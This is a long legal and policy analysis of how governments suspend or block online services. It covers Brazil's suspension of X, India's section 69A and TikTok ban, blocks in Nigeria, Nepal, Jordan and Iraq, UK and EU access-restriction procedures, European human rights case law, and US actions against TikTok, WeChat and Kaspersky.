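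On 26 September X told the court that it had complied and asked to return. Moraes refused the next day because X had not paid all its fines. A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024) breaks down the total of about R$28.6 million into the R$18.35 million already taken, R$10 million for the two days X was back online and R$300,000 over the missing representative. X then sent its payment to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, two days after Brazil's local elections. It had lasted around 40 days, according to Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024).

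### Whether the suspension was justified

By 30 August Moraes had few milder measures left. He had already tried fines, and Musk had publicly refused to obey. Internet providers can't block nine accounts on X, so once X refused to suspend them, providers could only block the whole service. X had agreed to suspend accounts in India and Turkey (Meyer and Bustamante, 2024, *Musk's X Banned in Brazil*), so its refusal in Brazil is hard to see as a consistent stand against censorship.

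X's decision to defy the court rather than appeal is easier to understand because on 16 August the same panel had refused to consider an X appeal in a similar case, holding that the company had no standing to contest blocks on its users' accounts. X also complained that the original orders were secret, which meant it couldn't tell the public what the court had ordered. Its decision to keep operating without a representative is still hard to defend.

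The suspension mostly affected people who had done nothing wrong. X had 24.3 million Brazilian users in 2023, according to Meyer and Bustamante. Lucas Conceição and Mariana Avelar, in Verfassungsblog's *Story of a Death Foretold* (2024), call the decision a very dangerous precedent and argue that it gave too little weight to the harm to users, many of whom used X for things other than politics. Reason Foundation's *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech* objects that the court also banned Telegram and the video site Rumble over a single blogger's profile.

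The legal basis was also uncertain. Article 12 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, allows temporary suspension as a penalty. State courts relied on the law for four orders blocking WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016, after the company failed to hand over encrypted messages. In the resulting Supreme Court case, Justice Rosa Weber argued that the penalty should apply only to activities such as collecting and storing data. The justices had not reached a final decision on the penalty's limits when their colleague Moraes suspended X.

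Meyer and Bustamante think a judge has good reason to make billionaires obey the law, but they worry about how much power Moraes held. He reportedly ran about 20 related inquiries, some into attacks on the court itself. The panel's vote only partly reduced that problem, because the justices saw the case after the block had begun.

The digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, in *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024), called the suspension proportionate and the VPN fine disproportionate. That seems about right, because X could end its suspension by complying, while users threatened with the fine had no control over what X did and had received no hearing. The court has since made the duty to have a representative more explicit. Its later ruling on platforms' liability, clarified in 2026, requires a representative with authority to answer to courts and administrative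 bodies, according to WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026).

### India's section 69A

Indian officials can block a service without going to a judge. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 lets the central government order intermediaries, including internet providers, app stores and platforms, to block public access to information. The permitted purposes closely match those in India's shutdown law, and officials must record their reasons in writing. Disobeying an order is punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Act's definition of information includes computer programs, which helps the government argue that it may block an entire app.

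The blocking rules of 2009 set out the normal procedure. A ministry or state government sends a request to a "designated officer", who must make reasonable efforts to find the person or intermediary responsible for the content and give them at least 48 hours to reply. The officer then chairs a committee that considers the request, with other members from the law, home affairs and information ministries and the national cybersecurity agency. If the committee recommends a block, the secretary of the information technology ministry decides whether to approve it.

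In an emergency, the secretary can sign an interim order without hearing anyone. The committee must receive the case within 48 hours, and if the secretary then decides against a permanent block, the service must be restored. A separate review committee meets at least every two months and can set aside unlawful orders. Its members are senior officials and, as on the committee that reviews shutdowns, none is a judge.

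Rule 16 requires strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. When India's Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), it relied partly on the duty to record reasons, which people could then challenge in court. Confidentiality makes such a challenge difficult because the people affected may never see those reasons. The government blocked Tanul Thakur's satirical website about dowries in 2018. He had to go to the Delhi High Court, which in 2022 told officials to give him a copy of the order and a hearing.

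On 29 June 2020, the Indian government used section 69A to ban TikTok and 58 other apps, including WeChat and UC Browser. Two weeks earlier, Chinese troops had killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. The ministry said it had received complaints that apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad, and called the banned apps a threat to India's sovereignty, defence and public order. TikTok had about 200 million Indian users. App stores removed it, internet providers blocked it, and TikTok stopped serving people who already had it installed.

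The government used the emergency procedure, so the companies got a hearing only after their apps were blocked. Officials sent them a long list of questions about their data practices and ownership, and in January 2021 made the bans permanent. The government published a press release but no detailed findings about each app. The data concerns may well have been real, but a single announcement covering 59 different apps, two weeks after a deadly clash, looks more like retaliation than 59 separate assessments. When TikTok's website briefly loaded for some Indian users in August 2025, the government said it had not lifted the block.

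### The Karnataka judgment against X

Indian officials also use a route with fewer safeguards. Under section 79(3)(b) of the same Act, a platform can lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it fails to remove unlawful material after the government notifies it. The Home Ministry's Sahyog portal lets many central and state agencies send these notices. X argued in the Karnataka High Court that the portal created a parallel blocking system, and that officials had to use section 69A, which provides for a hearing and committee review.

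On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the challenge and upheld the portal, which he described as an instrument of public good. He also held that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because that right belongs to Indian citizens and X is an American company. X said it would appeal. In October 2025 the government changed the rules so that generally only officials of at least joint secretary rank, or specially authorised senior police officers, could issue the notices.

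The ruling on citizenship affects any foreign service, because the company, which usually receives the order and has the money to fight it, can't use the most important right. Its users can, but because of the confidentiality rule they may not know that an order exists. X had already lost in the same court in June 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In that case, a different judge held that section 69A allows the government to block whole accounts as well as individual posts, and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees in costs.

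### Nigeria and Nepal

When Nigeria's government suspended Twitter in June 2021, it had much less to rely on than India's officials, who have a detailed law to follow. Twitter had deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari invoked the country's civil war in a threat to separatists. Two days later the information minister announced an indefinite suspension, saying the platform was being used for activities capable of undermining Nigeria's existence. The telecoms regulator told operators to block Twitter, and the attorney general ordered the prosecution of people who continued to use it.

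The government lifted the block after seven months, on 13 January 2022, saying that Twitter had agreed to register in Nigeria, appoint a local representative and pay taxes. These demands had little to do with the deleted post, which shows that a government can use a block to bargain for things it already wanted.

The Nigerian group SERAP and other plaintiffs challenged Nigeria's suspension of Twitter in the ECOWAS court. In June 2021, while the block was in force, the court issued an interim order telling the government not to prosecute people for using Twitter. In July 2022, following its reasoning in the Togo case, the court held that no law had authorised the suspension and ordered Nigeria not to repeat it. Twitter had been back for six months by then, so the interim order was probably more useful to ordinary Nigerians.

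Nepal's Supreme Court had told the government to make foreign platforms register, and in late August 2025 the government gave them seven days to do so. TikTok and Viber were among the few that had registered. On 4 September the communications ministry ordered internet providers to block 26 others, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. Many Nepalis used these services to speak to relatives working abroad.

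Young people, already angry about corruption, protested on 8 September, and at least 19 people died when police opened fire. The government restored the platforms that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as protesters burned the parliament building. The block was only one cause of the revolt, but it gave people with different complaints a shared one. Failure to register is also a weak reason to cut off most of a country's online conversation, since a government can fine the company without punishing its users.

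### The Telegram blocks in Jordan and Iraq

Jordan and Iraq announced blocks on Telegram on 16 November 2026. Jordan's Public Security Directorate said the app had given people spaces to promote extremism and commit cybercrimes, according to Xinhua's *Jordan blocks Telegram app over national security concerns* (2026). Jordan had suffered a deadly attack on a church in the south in late October and a stabbing in the capital in early November that killed a security officer. Al-Monitor's *Jordan and Iraq block Telegram app over national security concerns* (2026) reports that no group had claimed either attack.

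Iraq's media regulator blocked Telegram on the prime minister's instructions, saying the company had failed to deal with unlawful content. It gave Telegram 30 days to comply and described the block as a way to compel the company to review Iraqi content. Telegram denied the accusations and said it used automated systems and moderators to remove terrorist material. Iraq had also blocked the app in 2023, when it accused Telegram of mishandling users' data. It restored access a week later, after saying the company had responded to the security authorities' requirements.

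The Iraqi statement did not identify the offending channels, the steps Telegram had to take or what would happen after 30 days, according to anoni.net's *OONI measurements of the Telegram blocks in Iraq and Jordan* (2026), which relied on a news report of the statement. Officials may have told Telegram more in private, but without these details the public can't judge whether the block is necessary or whether Telegram has met the conditions. This makes it easy for the government to change the conditions.

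Volunteers in Iraq and Jordan run OONI Probe, free software that checks for blocks by testing whether they can reach Telegram's servers and web version. In Iraq, 33 of 72 tests on 16 November showed signs of blocking, and every test did from the next day. Results for WhatsApp and Signal stayed at their usual level that week, so Iraq seems not to have cut off those two services along with Telegram. Jordan had only a handful of tests a day, but all of them showed the same signs from 16 November. The blocks were still in force in both countries on 20 November. The tests don't reveal the blocking method, so they can't rule out damage to smaller services that nobody was testing.

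### Regulators that must ask a judge

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, one body requests a block and another orders it. In Britain, Ofcom can apply for an access restriction order under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, provides for a temporary restriction of access. Article 51 sets out the procedure, and Article 82 allows the European Commission to start it against "very large" services, which have at least 45 million users in the EU.

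| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Ofcom | The national regulator where the company is established, sometimes at the Commission's request |
| Who signs | A judge | A national court or other judicial authority |
| What the company must have done | Broken a duty and failed to fix it; Ofcom normally also needs a defied decision or likely defiance | Continued an infringement that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's life or safety |
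| What must come first | Cutting off payments, advertising and search, unless that would probably not be enough | All the regulator's other powers, plus a demand that the company's management produce a plan to fix the problem |
| Prior notice | Normal, but Ofcom can apply without it if it explains why | At least two weeks for written comments, or 14 working days when the Commission starts the process |
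| Time limit | An expiry date set by the judge | Four weeks, renewable up to a maximum number of times set by the court |

Ofcom can act faster than its EU counterparts. If the risk of harm is serious enough, it can go to court before making a formal decision against a service, and a judge can grant an interim order when a breach looks likely but is not yet proved. Article 51 gives EU regulators no comparable shortcut. The comment period alone takes two weeks, which makes the Article 51 power nearly useless for an event like a riot. It is better suited to a platform that has ignored a regulator for months while people use the platform to organise attacks.

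In July 2023, during riots in France, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, suggested that authorities could ban platforms that failed to remove calls for violence promptly. After dozens of civil society groups asked him to clarify, he described suspension as a last resort that would need a court order. The law's text supports his later description. The Commission can ask the national regulator to act, but it can't itself order internet providers to block a platform.

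Neither power had led to a block by the start of 2026. Ofcom had relied on fines and threats of further measures, and some smaller services had cut off British visitors instead of complying. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, left the service running. The conditions for a block may be too demanding, or milder penalties may usually work. Both laws came fully into force too recently to tell.

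Moraes cited the Digital Services Act when he suspended X, although he had no equivalent procedure to follow. Under Article 51 of the Act, a regulator would have had to collect comments for two weeks and then persuade a separate court to block X, which the court could have done for four weeks at a time. The threats against police officers might have met the requirement of a danger to life or safety, but his fear that X would spread disinformation before the elections would not have been enough.

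### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

All 27 EU members and the United Kingdom are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, has ruled several times on blocks that affected lawful content.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) arose from a Turkish court's attempt to block one website that it believed insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The site used Google Sites, a free service for hosting web pages. The telecoms authority said it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed to the wider block. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own unrelated academic site.

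The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. Turkish law allowed courts to block particular offending publications, but not clearly an entire hosting service. The Turkish court had also accepted the authority's technical advice without asking whether a narrower measure would work or how many other people would lose access. The European court said a blocking law needs tight control over the scope of bans and effective court review to prevent abuse.

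*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) also concerned a site blocked by accident. Russia's drug control agency objected to a site of cannabis-themed folk tales, and the internet regulator had providers block its IP address. Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing shared that address, so it was blocked too. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must make sure a block strictly targets illegal content, whatever technical method they use. Russian law failed because it let officials order blocks without a court's approval, required no notice to the owners of other affected sites, and did not make officials consider the harm to those sites. When Kharitonov challenged the block in Russia, the courts reviewed whether the agency had acted within its powers, but not whether the harm to him was justified.

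Under these rulings, a blocking law must state clearly whether officials may block a whole platform, and someone must assess the effect on lawful users before the block begins. Owners of affected sites need a way to learn about the order, and a court must be able to decide whether it is proportionate. The rulings still allow some blocks on entire services. The British and EU procedures could probably meet these requirements, but an indefinite suspension by a minister, like Nigeria's, almost certainly could not.

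Users can sometimes bring these cases too. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three academics who used YouTube for their work successfully challenged a block that had lasted from 2008 to 2010. The year before, the European Court of Human Rights had rejected a complaint from Yaman Akdeniz, an ordinary user of two blocked music sites, partly because he could still get music in many other ways. A challenge is therefore more likely to succeed when the service offers something hard to replace.

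The European Court of Human Rights can take years to rule. Russia blocked Kharitonov's site in December 2012, the court ruled in his favour in June 2020, and Russia left the Convention system two years later. National courts can act while a block is still in force. When Turkey blocked Twitter in March 2014, its Constitutional Court found that the block on the whole site had no proper legal basis, and users regained access within two weeks.

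## United States measures against foreign-owned apps

American officials trying to remove a foreign-owned app have generally forbidden American companies to do business with it, rather than telling internet providers to block it. App stores then stop offering the app, and hosting firms stop running it. President Trump tried this against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, using emergency powers, but the courts stopped him. In 2024 the Commerce Department used a slower procedure to force the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky out of the American market. The same year Congress passed a law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld and Trump then left unenforced for a year.

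### The emergency orders of 2020

On 6 August 2020, about five weeks after India banned TikTok, Trump signed two executive orders under IEEPA, one targeting TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and the other targeting WeChat, a messaging and payment app from the Chinese company Tencent. IEEPA requires a national emergency, and Trump relied on one he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology that adversaries might exploit. The orders prohibited "transactions" with the two companies but gave the commerce secretary 45 days to decide which transactions the ban covered.

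The secretary published the lists on 18 September. Two days later, app stores would have to drop WeChat, and hosting firms, payment services and companies carrying its traffic would have to stop supporting it. App stores had until 27 September to drop TikTok, but its hosting and traffic services could continue until 12 November, which left ByteDance time to negotiate a sale. Both lists covered only business-to-business transactions, and the government stressed that it would not punish anyone for using the apps. However, the secretary said that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

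### The Berman Amendment

Since 1977, IEEPA has barred the president from regulating or prohibiting personal communications that don't involve a transfer of anything of value. Federal officials nevertheless seized shipments of magazines and books from countries under embargo, and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for publications from Cuba. Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which added an exception for the import and export of "information or informational materials." The statute's examples include films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to any format or medium of transmission.

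Both exceptions apply to regulation "directly or indirectly". The government had written its 2020 prohibitions to apply to companies such as Apple, without mentioning videos or messages. Whether this wording avoided the exceptions depended mostly on what "indirectly" meant.

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban on WeChat on First Amendment grounds. It ruled on 19 September, the day before the ban would have taken effect. WeChat users had brought the case, and Tencent, the app's owner, was not a plaintiff. The app had 19 million regular users in the United States, many with relatives in China, where the government blocks Facebook and WhatsApp. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity that served more than 400 people through WeChat, most of them elderly or with limited English. The charity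 kept their contact details and medical information on the app, and Peng knew of no way to move them to another one.

Judge Laurel Beeler found that WeChat users had raised "serious questions" about free speech. This standard is lower than showing that they would probably win, but meeting it can justify a temporary injunction when the hardship would fall mostly on those seeking it. Even if the ban was unrelated to the content of messages, it seemed to burden far more speech than necessary. The government had only modest evidence about WeChat itself, despite plenty about China in general, and it could have started by barring the app from government devices.

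Beeler was less persuaded by the users' IEEPA argument. On the record so far, she could not conclude that withdrawing technical support from an app amounted to prohibiting personal communication. The Justice Department then gave her more national security evidence and asked her to lift the injunction during its appeal (Goldman, 2020, *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*), but she refused.

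### Effect or purpose

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington, where Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, a few hours before it was due to begin. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols (2020) reasoned that TikTok users exchange films, photographs and news, and that the ban was designed to stop all Americans from doing so. He also reasoned that the government could not justify the prohibitions by calling them a regulation of commerce, because Congress had protected "commercial" informational materials.

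The government also argued that Congress could not have meant to leave the president powerless while a foreign state came to dominate the country's data services. Nichols thought this argument had some merit but found no support for it in the statute. Congress had explicitly protected news wires, even though they are also an obvious channel for foreign propaganda.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who earned money from TikTok videos won a broader injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania on 30 October. Judge Wendy Beetlestone held that the prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials, whatever the government's purpose, because they would stop over 100 million Americans from exchanging them. Before 1988, the government had routinely defended trade sanctions by arguing that they affected publications only incidentally. In her view,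 Congress added the word "indirectly" to the statute to end that defence.

The government asked Beetlestone to limit the injunction to the three plaintiffs. She pointed out that hosting firms support the app as a whole and cannot keep it running just for three people and their followers, so the injunction had to cover the entire country. A few individual users can therefore hold up a nationwide ban, at least when the prohibited service can't be divided. When the government objected that her reading of the law created an "IEEPA-free zone", Beetlestone replied that Congress had created it.

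Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions on 7 December. This second opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), reached the same result as Beetlestone by a different test. Nichols held that a rule regulates something indirectly only if controlling that thing is one of the rule's aims. He gave the example of the government closing the New York Times. IEEPA might allow this if the paper were smuggling drugs alongside its copies, but not if the government's purpose were to keep out Russian propaganda, even if it acted through the paper's banks and ink suppliers.

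TikTok won under this test because of the Commerce Department's internal memorandum. It gave two reasons for the ban, keeping Americans' data out of China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of America, and it defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio", which covers nearly everything on TikTok. If the memorandum had concerned only location records and contact lists, the ban might have survived Nichols's test but would still have failed Beetlestone's. The difference between the two tests could matter for any service whose main product is words or pictures, including an AI model.

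Nichols also found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily. The department had written in a memorandum that it could not mitigate the risk from TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app completely. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell by 12 November, yet the government admitted in court that the ban would have started that day even if the sale had gone through. Courts usually defer to officials' judgments about danger, but much less so when officials ignore a solution mentioned in their own documents.

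The Biden administration revoked both orders in June 2021, and the appeals ended without a ruling on which judge had read the Berman Amendment correctly. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications*, called Beetlestone's injunction extraordinary because it blocked a president's use of national security emergency powers. It is less extraordinary given that the plaintiffs asked her to decide whether Congress had allowed this particular response, not whether there was an emergency.

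### How the Commerce Department removed Kaspersky

The emergency order of May 2019 had also given the Commerce Department a more general power to prohibit transactions in information and communications technology, or allow them on conditions, if a foreign adversary controls the supplier and the risk to the United States is too high. Under regulations from 2021, officials review the transactions, consult other departments and send the company an initial determination that explains what they propose to do. The company normally has 30 days to dispute the findings or suggest ways to reduce the risk. Officials then consult the other departments again and issue a final determination.

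Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, was the first to go through the whole process and lose its American market. Commerce appears to have opened the case in 2021, based on the case number, and it sent the initial determination in October 2023.

Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer. It can read almost any file and regularly installs new code that the owner never examines. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to hand over data, install malicious code or withhold an update before an attack. Kaspersky denied that it would cooperate and proposed safeguards, including outside checks on its products. Commerce decided that no safeguard would be enough while the company remained subject to Russian law and controlled the software. Commerce's public case was mainly about what Russia could make Kaspersky do, and less about Kaspersky's past conduct.

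Commerce announced the final determination on 20 June 2024 and ended the business in stages.

| From | What Kaspersky could no longer do |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2024 | Make new agreements to supply the covered products to people in the United States |
| 29 September 2024 | Send updates to existing American customers or run its cloud-based threat detection network in the country |

From the later date, other companies also had to stop reselling Kaspersky software or building it into their own products. Customers could legally keep using their copies, but antivirus software is of little use without updates on new viruses, so the ban on updates ended the service almost as effectively as switching it off. The schedule gave customers just over three months to find a replacement, far longer than WeChat's users would have had in 2020.

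In September, Kaspersky used its update system to replace its own program with UltraAV, another company's product, on some customers' computers. Customers complained that they had not agreed to the change. The Commerce Department had been worried about Kaspersky's power to make this kind of change.

Kaspersky closed its American business instead of challenging the determination, so no court ruled on it. The Commerce Department's power still comes from IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment still limits it. The amendment was not much of an obstacle here because antivirus software is not a means of publishing views. A determination against a social network would raise the same problem that defeated the 2020 orders, and giving the company 30 days to respond would not fix it. The procedure is also slow. If Kaspersky was as dangerous as officials concluded, Americans were exposed to that danger for about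 three years while the case went on.

The department has since used the power against a whole class of products. In January 2025 it issued a rule on internet-connected cars that bars certain Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and hardware starting with model year 2030. Drivers can keep the cars they already have, so the rule is closer to keeping a product off the market than to suspending a service.

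### What the 2024 law requires

While the Commerce Department was working on Kaspersky, ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the government that would have let it keep TikTok. Officials decided that its proposal did not reduce the risk enough. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Act did not depend on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment did not apply to it.

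The Act's main prohibition applies to app stores and internet hosting services, and users face no penalty. It names the apps of ByteDance and TikTok directly. The president can add another app, after public notice and a report, if a company controlled by a foreign adversary operates it and the president finds that it poses a significant threat to national security. This power covers only services that let people create and share content and have more than a million monthly users. It does not cover companies that have an app mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

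ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president would have to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app. The American business also could not keep any operational relationship with former affiliates that a foreign adversary still controlled, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. This second requirement is demanding because the algorithm, which ByteDance develops in China, accounts for much of TikTok's value.

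The prohibitions were due to start on 19 January 2025. The president could postpone them once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a divestiture, significant progress towards it and binding legal agreements to complete it. Until the prohibitions began, users could ask TikTok for a copy of their data to take elsewhere.

The Act also allows only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to hear challenges to it. This prevented a repeat of 2020, when separate lawsuits in three trial courts each produced an injunction. Anyone contesting the Act itself had 165 days to file, until 6 October 2024. People challenging a later decision under the Act have 90 days.

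The penalties explain why companies took the law seriously. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to TikTok Divestiture Law* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated TikTok because of a company's violation. For all 170 million users, the maximum would be:

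170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

A single company might owe less than that, because it would be liable only for the users it had served and a court could impose a smaller penalty. But a store that helped just one million people update the app would still risk a penalty of $5 billion.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and decided it a week later, two days before the ban was due to take effect. All nine justices agreed that the law could stand.

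The U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed on whether the law on TikTok's ownership raised a free speech issue. The majority doubted that a rule about who owns a company directly regulates expression, and no one had cited a case that treated such a rule that way. But everyone accepted that ByteDance could not complete a sale in time, so the law would work as a ban. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have decided that it did, because TikTok selects and arranges videos, which the Court had recently treated as expression, and the law stopped companies from distributing the result.

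The Supreme Court found the law content-neutral because it applied to TikTok regardless of what users posted, and TikTok could avoid the ban only by changing its owner. Judges are usually suspicious of laws that single out one speaker, but the justices thought that TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of data it collected justified treating it differently. They added that a law against any other speaker would need its own analysis.

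The government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly adjust the algorithm to influence what Americans watched. That reason looks much more like an objection to content. The majority did not decide whether it was one, because they concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. That conclusion is probably the weakest step in the opinion, because the law specifically forbids cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, as one would expect from legislators worried about propaganda. The Court answered that ByteDance trains the algorithm on users' data, so cooperation would give it a reason to keep sending that data to China.

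TikTok suggested milder measures, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and the security agreement it had already proposed. Under intermediate scrutiny, the availability of milder options was not enough to invalidate the law. The Court also gave substantial weight to the government's predictions. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get it. The Court accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok to collect such data, but thought it reasonable to infer that it could.

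Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler considered similar fears about WeChat in 2020 and found the evidence thin. By 2025 the government had a much fuller record on TikTok, including years of failed negotiations, and large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed the 2024 TikTok law. The Supreme Court described that law as a conditional ban, which ByteDance could end by selling TikTok. Judge Carl Nichols had noted that the 2020 prohibitions on TikTok had no such condition.

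Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the majority had not relied on the propaganda argument, since what some call covert manipulation others call "editorial discretion". He was also glad that it had not considered classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. He was persuaded by TikTok's ability to collect information about people who had never used it, such as the names and photos in a user's contact list. Warning users about the risk would not protect those people. Gorsuch also objected, fairly, that he could not be as certain as he would have liked when the Court had only a fortnight to decide a case affecting 170 million people.

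### A year of non-enforcement

TikTok blocked its American users on the evening of 18 January 2025. It began restoring service the next day, after President-elect Trump promised an order delaying the ban. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February.

On 20 January Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He extended the delay four times.

| Order signed | No enforcement until |
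|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Congress had allowed a single extension, which could have lasted only until 19 April 2025, but Trump never used it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that in his January order he neither cited the extension provision nor claimed any progress towards a sale.

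The January order's promise not to enforce the law for 75 days was not very reassuring to companies facing billions of dollars in penalties. The government had told the Supreme Court that it could sue over a violation for up to five years afterwards, so a company that helped TikTok in 2025 might be sued under the next president. The order therefore also directed the attorney general to send the companies letters saying that they had broken no law.

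The Justice Department released the letters in July 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists ten recipients: Akamai, Amazon, Apple, Digital Realty, Fastly, Google, LG Electronics USA, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile US. They include network and hosting firms that most TikTok users have probably never heard of, which suggests how many companies an order against suppliers can reach.

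According to the letters, Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. Attorney General Pam Bondi concluded that the Act should be read not to infringe on those powers, and that the companies therefore had not violated it. In many of the letters, the department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the recipient for the period covered by the orders.

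Presidents often decline to enforce laws, and courts generally give them a lot of room to set priorities. The letters were unusual because they also declared the conduct lawful and tried to bind later administrations. ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban* compares them with President Obama's decision to defer the deportation of immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. Obama's administration said it could revoke the deferrals, did not claim that they made anyone's presence lawful, and continued to enforce immigration law against others. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, said recent presidents had not suspended a law entirely or granted immunity for violations in advance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the refusal to enforce the TikTok ban "just breathtaking", given the president's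 constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

Bondi's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act. Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce, and it considered how much delay the president might need before allowing 90 days, with conditions. If a president can set the deadline aside because a shutdown would be inconvenient for foreign policy, the conditions have no purpose. A later attorney general could argue that the department had no authority to give up the claims. The companies would reply that they had relied on the government's written promise, and a judge might well sympathise.

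Nobody found an easy way to bring the question before a court, because a plaintiff must show an injury from the non-enforcement, and it is hard to say who is injured when an app stays available. People harmed by a suspension can usually identify themselves, as Peng and Marland did, but those it is meant to protect often can't, especially when the danger is that a foreign government might one day read their data.

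### The joint venture

Trump announced a plan for a qualified divestiture in his order of 25 September 2025, and the parties completed it in January 2026. A new company, the TikTok U.S. Data Security Joint Venture, took over the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX are the managing investors and hold 15% each. Americans own a majority of the venture and hold most of its board seats.

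The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal advice, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that federal employees may now use the American version of TikTok if their agencies allow it. The opinion, dated 16 July, concerns an earlier law, from 2022, that removed TikTok from federal devices and covers apps developed or provided by ByteDance or an entity "owned by" ByteDance. It does not defend the year in which the later law was not enforced.

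The office's main argument is that "owned" means having a controlling stake. People call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because he controls it, but they would not call someone with a few shares an owner. The 2024 Act also sets a 20% threshold for foreign control by ownership, and ByteDance's stake is just below that. The office acknowledged that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government devices, since it included a divestiture exception in the 2024 Act but not in the 2022 law.

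To show that ownership can mean control, the office's opinion quotes a court's remark that a reasonable person could think a company's largest shareholder owns or controls it. The remark fits the facts awkwardly because the office applies it to the three managing investors as a group, and each individually holds a smaller stake than ByteDance does.

The opinion also relies on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel to describe how the company operates. According to the letter, Oracle's American cloud holds the sensitive user data, ByteDance's staff and systems can't directly access it, and outside experts audit the security programme. The venture is also retraining the recommendation algorithm on American data. The Office of Legal Counsel infers from this that ByteDance did not develop the current app. That seems generous, since retraining an algorithm is different from designing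 a new one.

The opinion accepts Trump's determination that the deal meets the 2024 Act without examining it. Keeping ByteDance's stake under 20% is not enough to comply, because the Act also forbids any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance. A challenger would have to show an injury and file in the D.C. Circuit within 90 days of the president's determination. If that period began with the September order, it ended on 24 December 2025, about a month before the joint venture took over the app.

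## App-store removals and informal government pressure

Attorney General Pam Bondi had sent Apple letters reassuring it about carrying TikTok. On 2 October 2025, she demanded that Apple remove a different app, ICEBlock, which people used to report sightings of immigration officers. Apple removed it the same day, although no statute required it to.

The App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app on most iPhones, so a government that gets Apple to remove an app can keep new users from installing it without dealing with the company that runs the service. Android phones accept apps from other sources, so removal from Google Play limits access less.

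### How a removal demand works

A telecoms regulator that wants a VPN app removed might write to Apple, naming the app and citing the law it thinks the app breaks. Apple says it objects to demands that have no valid legal basis, are unclear or too broad, or don't sufficiently demonstrate a violation. If Apple accepts the demand, it normally removes the app only from that country's store.

Courts and police send demands too. Google's *Government requests to remove content* says that users sometimes forward court orders. Google says in *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* that it checks each demand against local law and tries to narrow any that are too broad.

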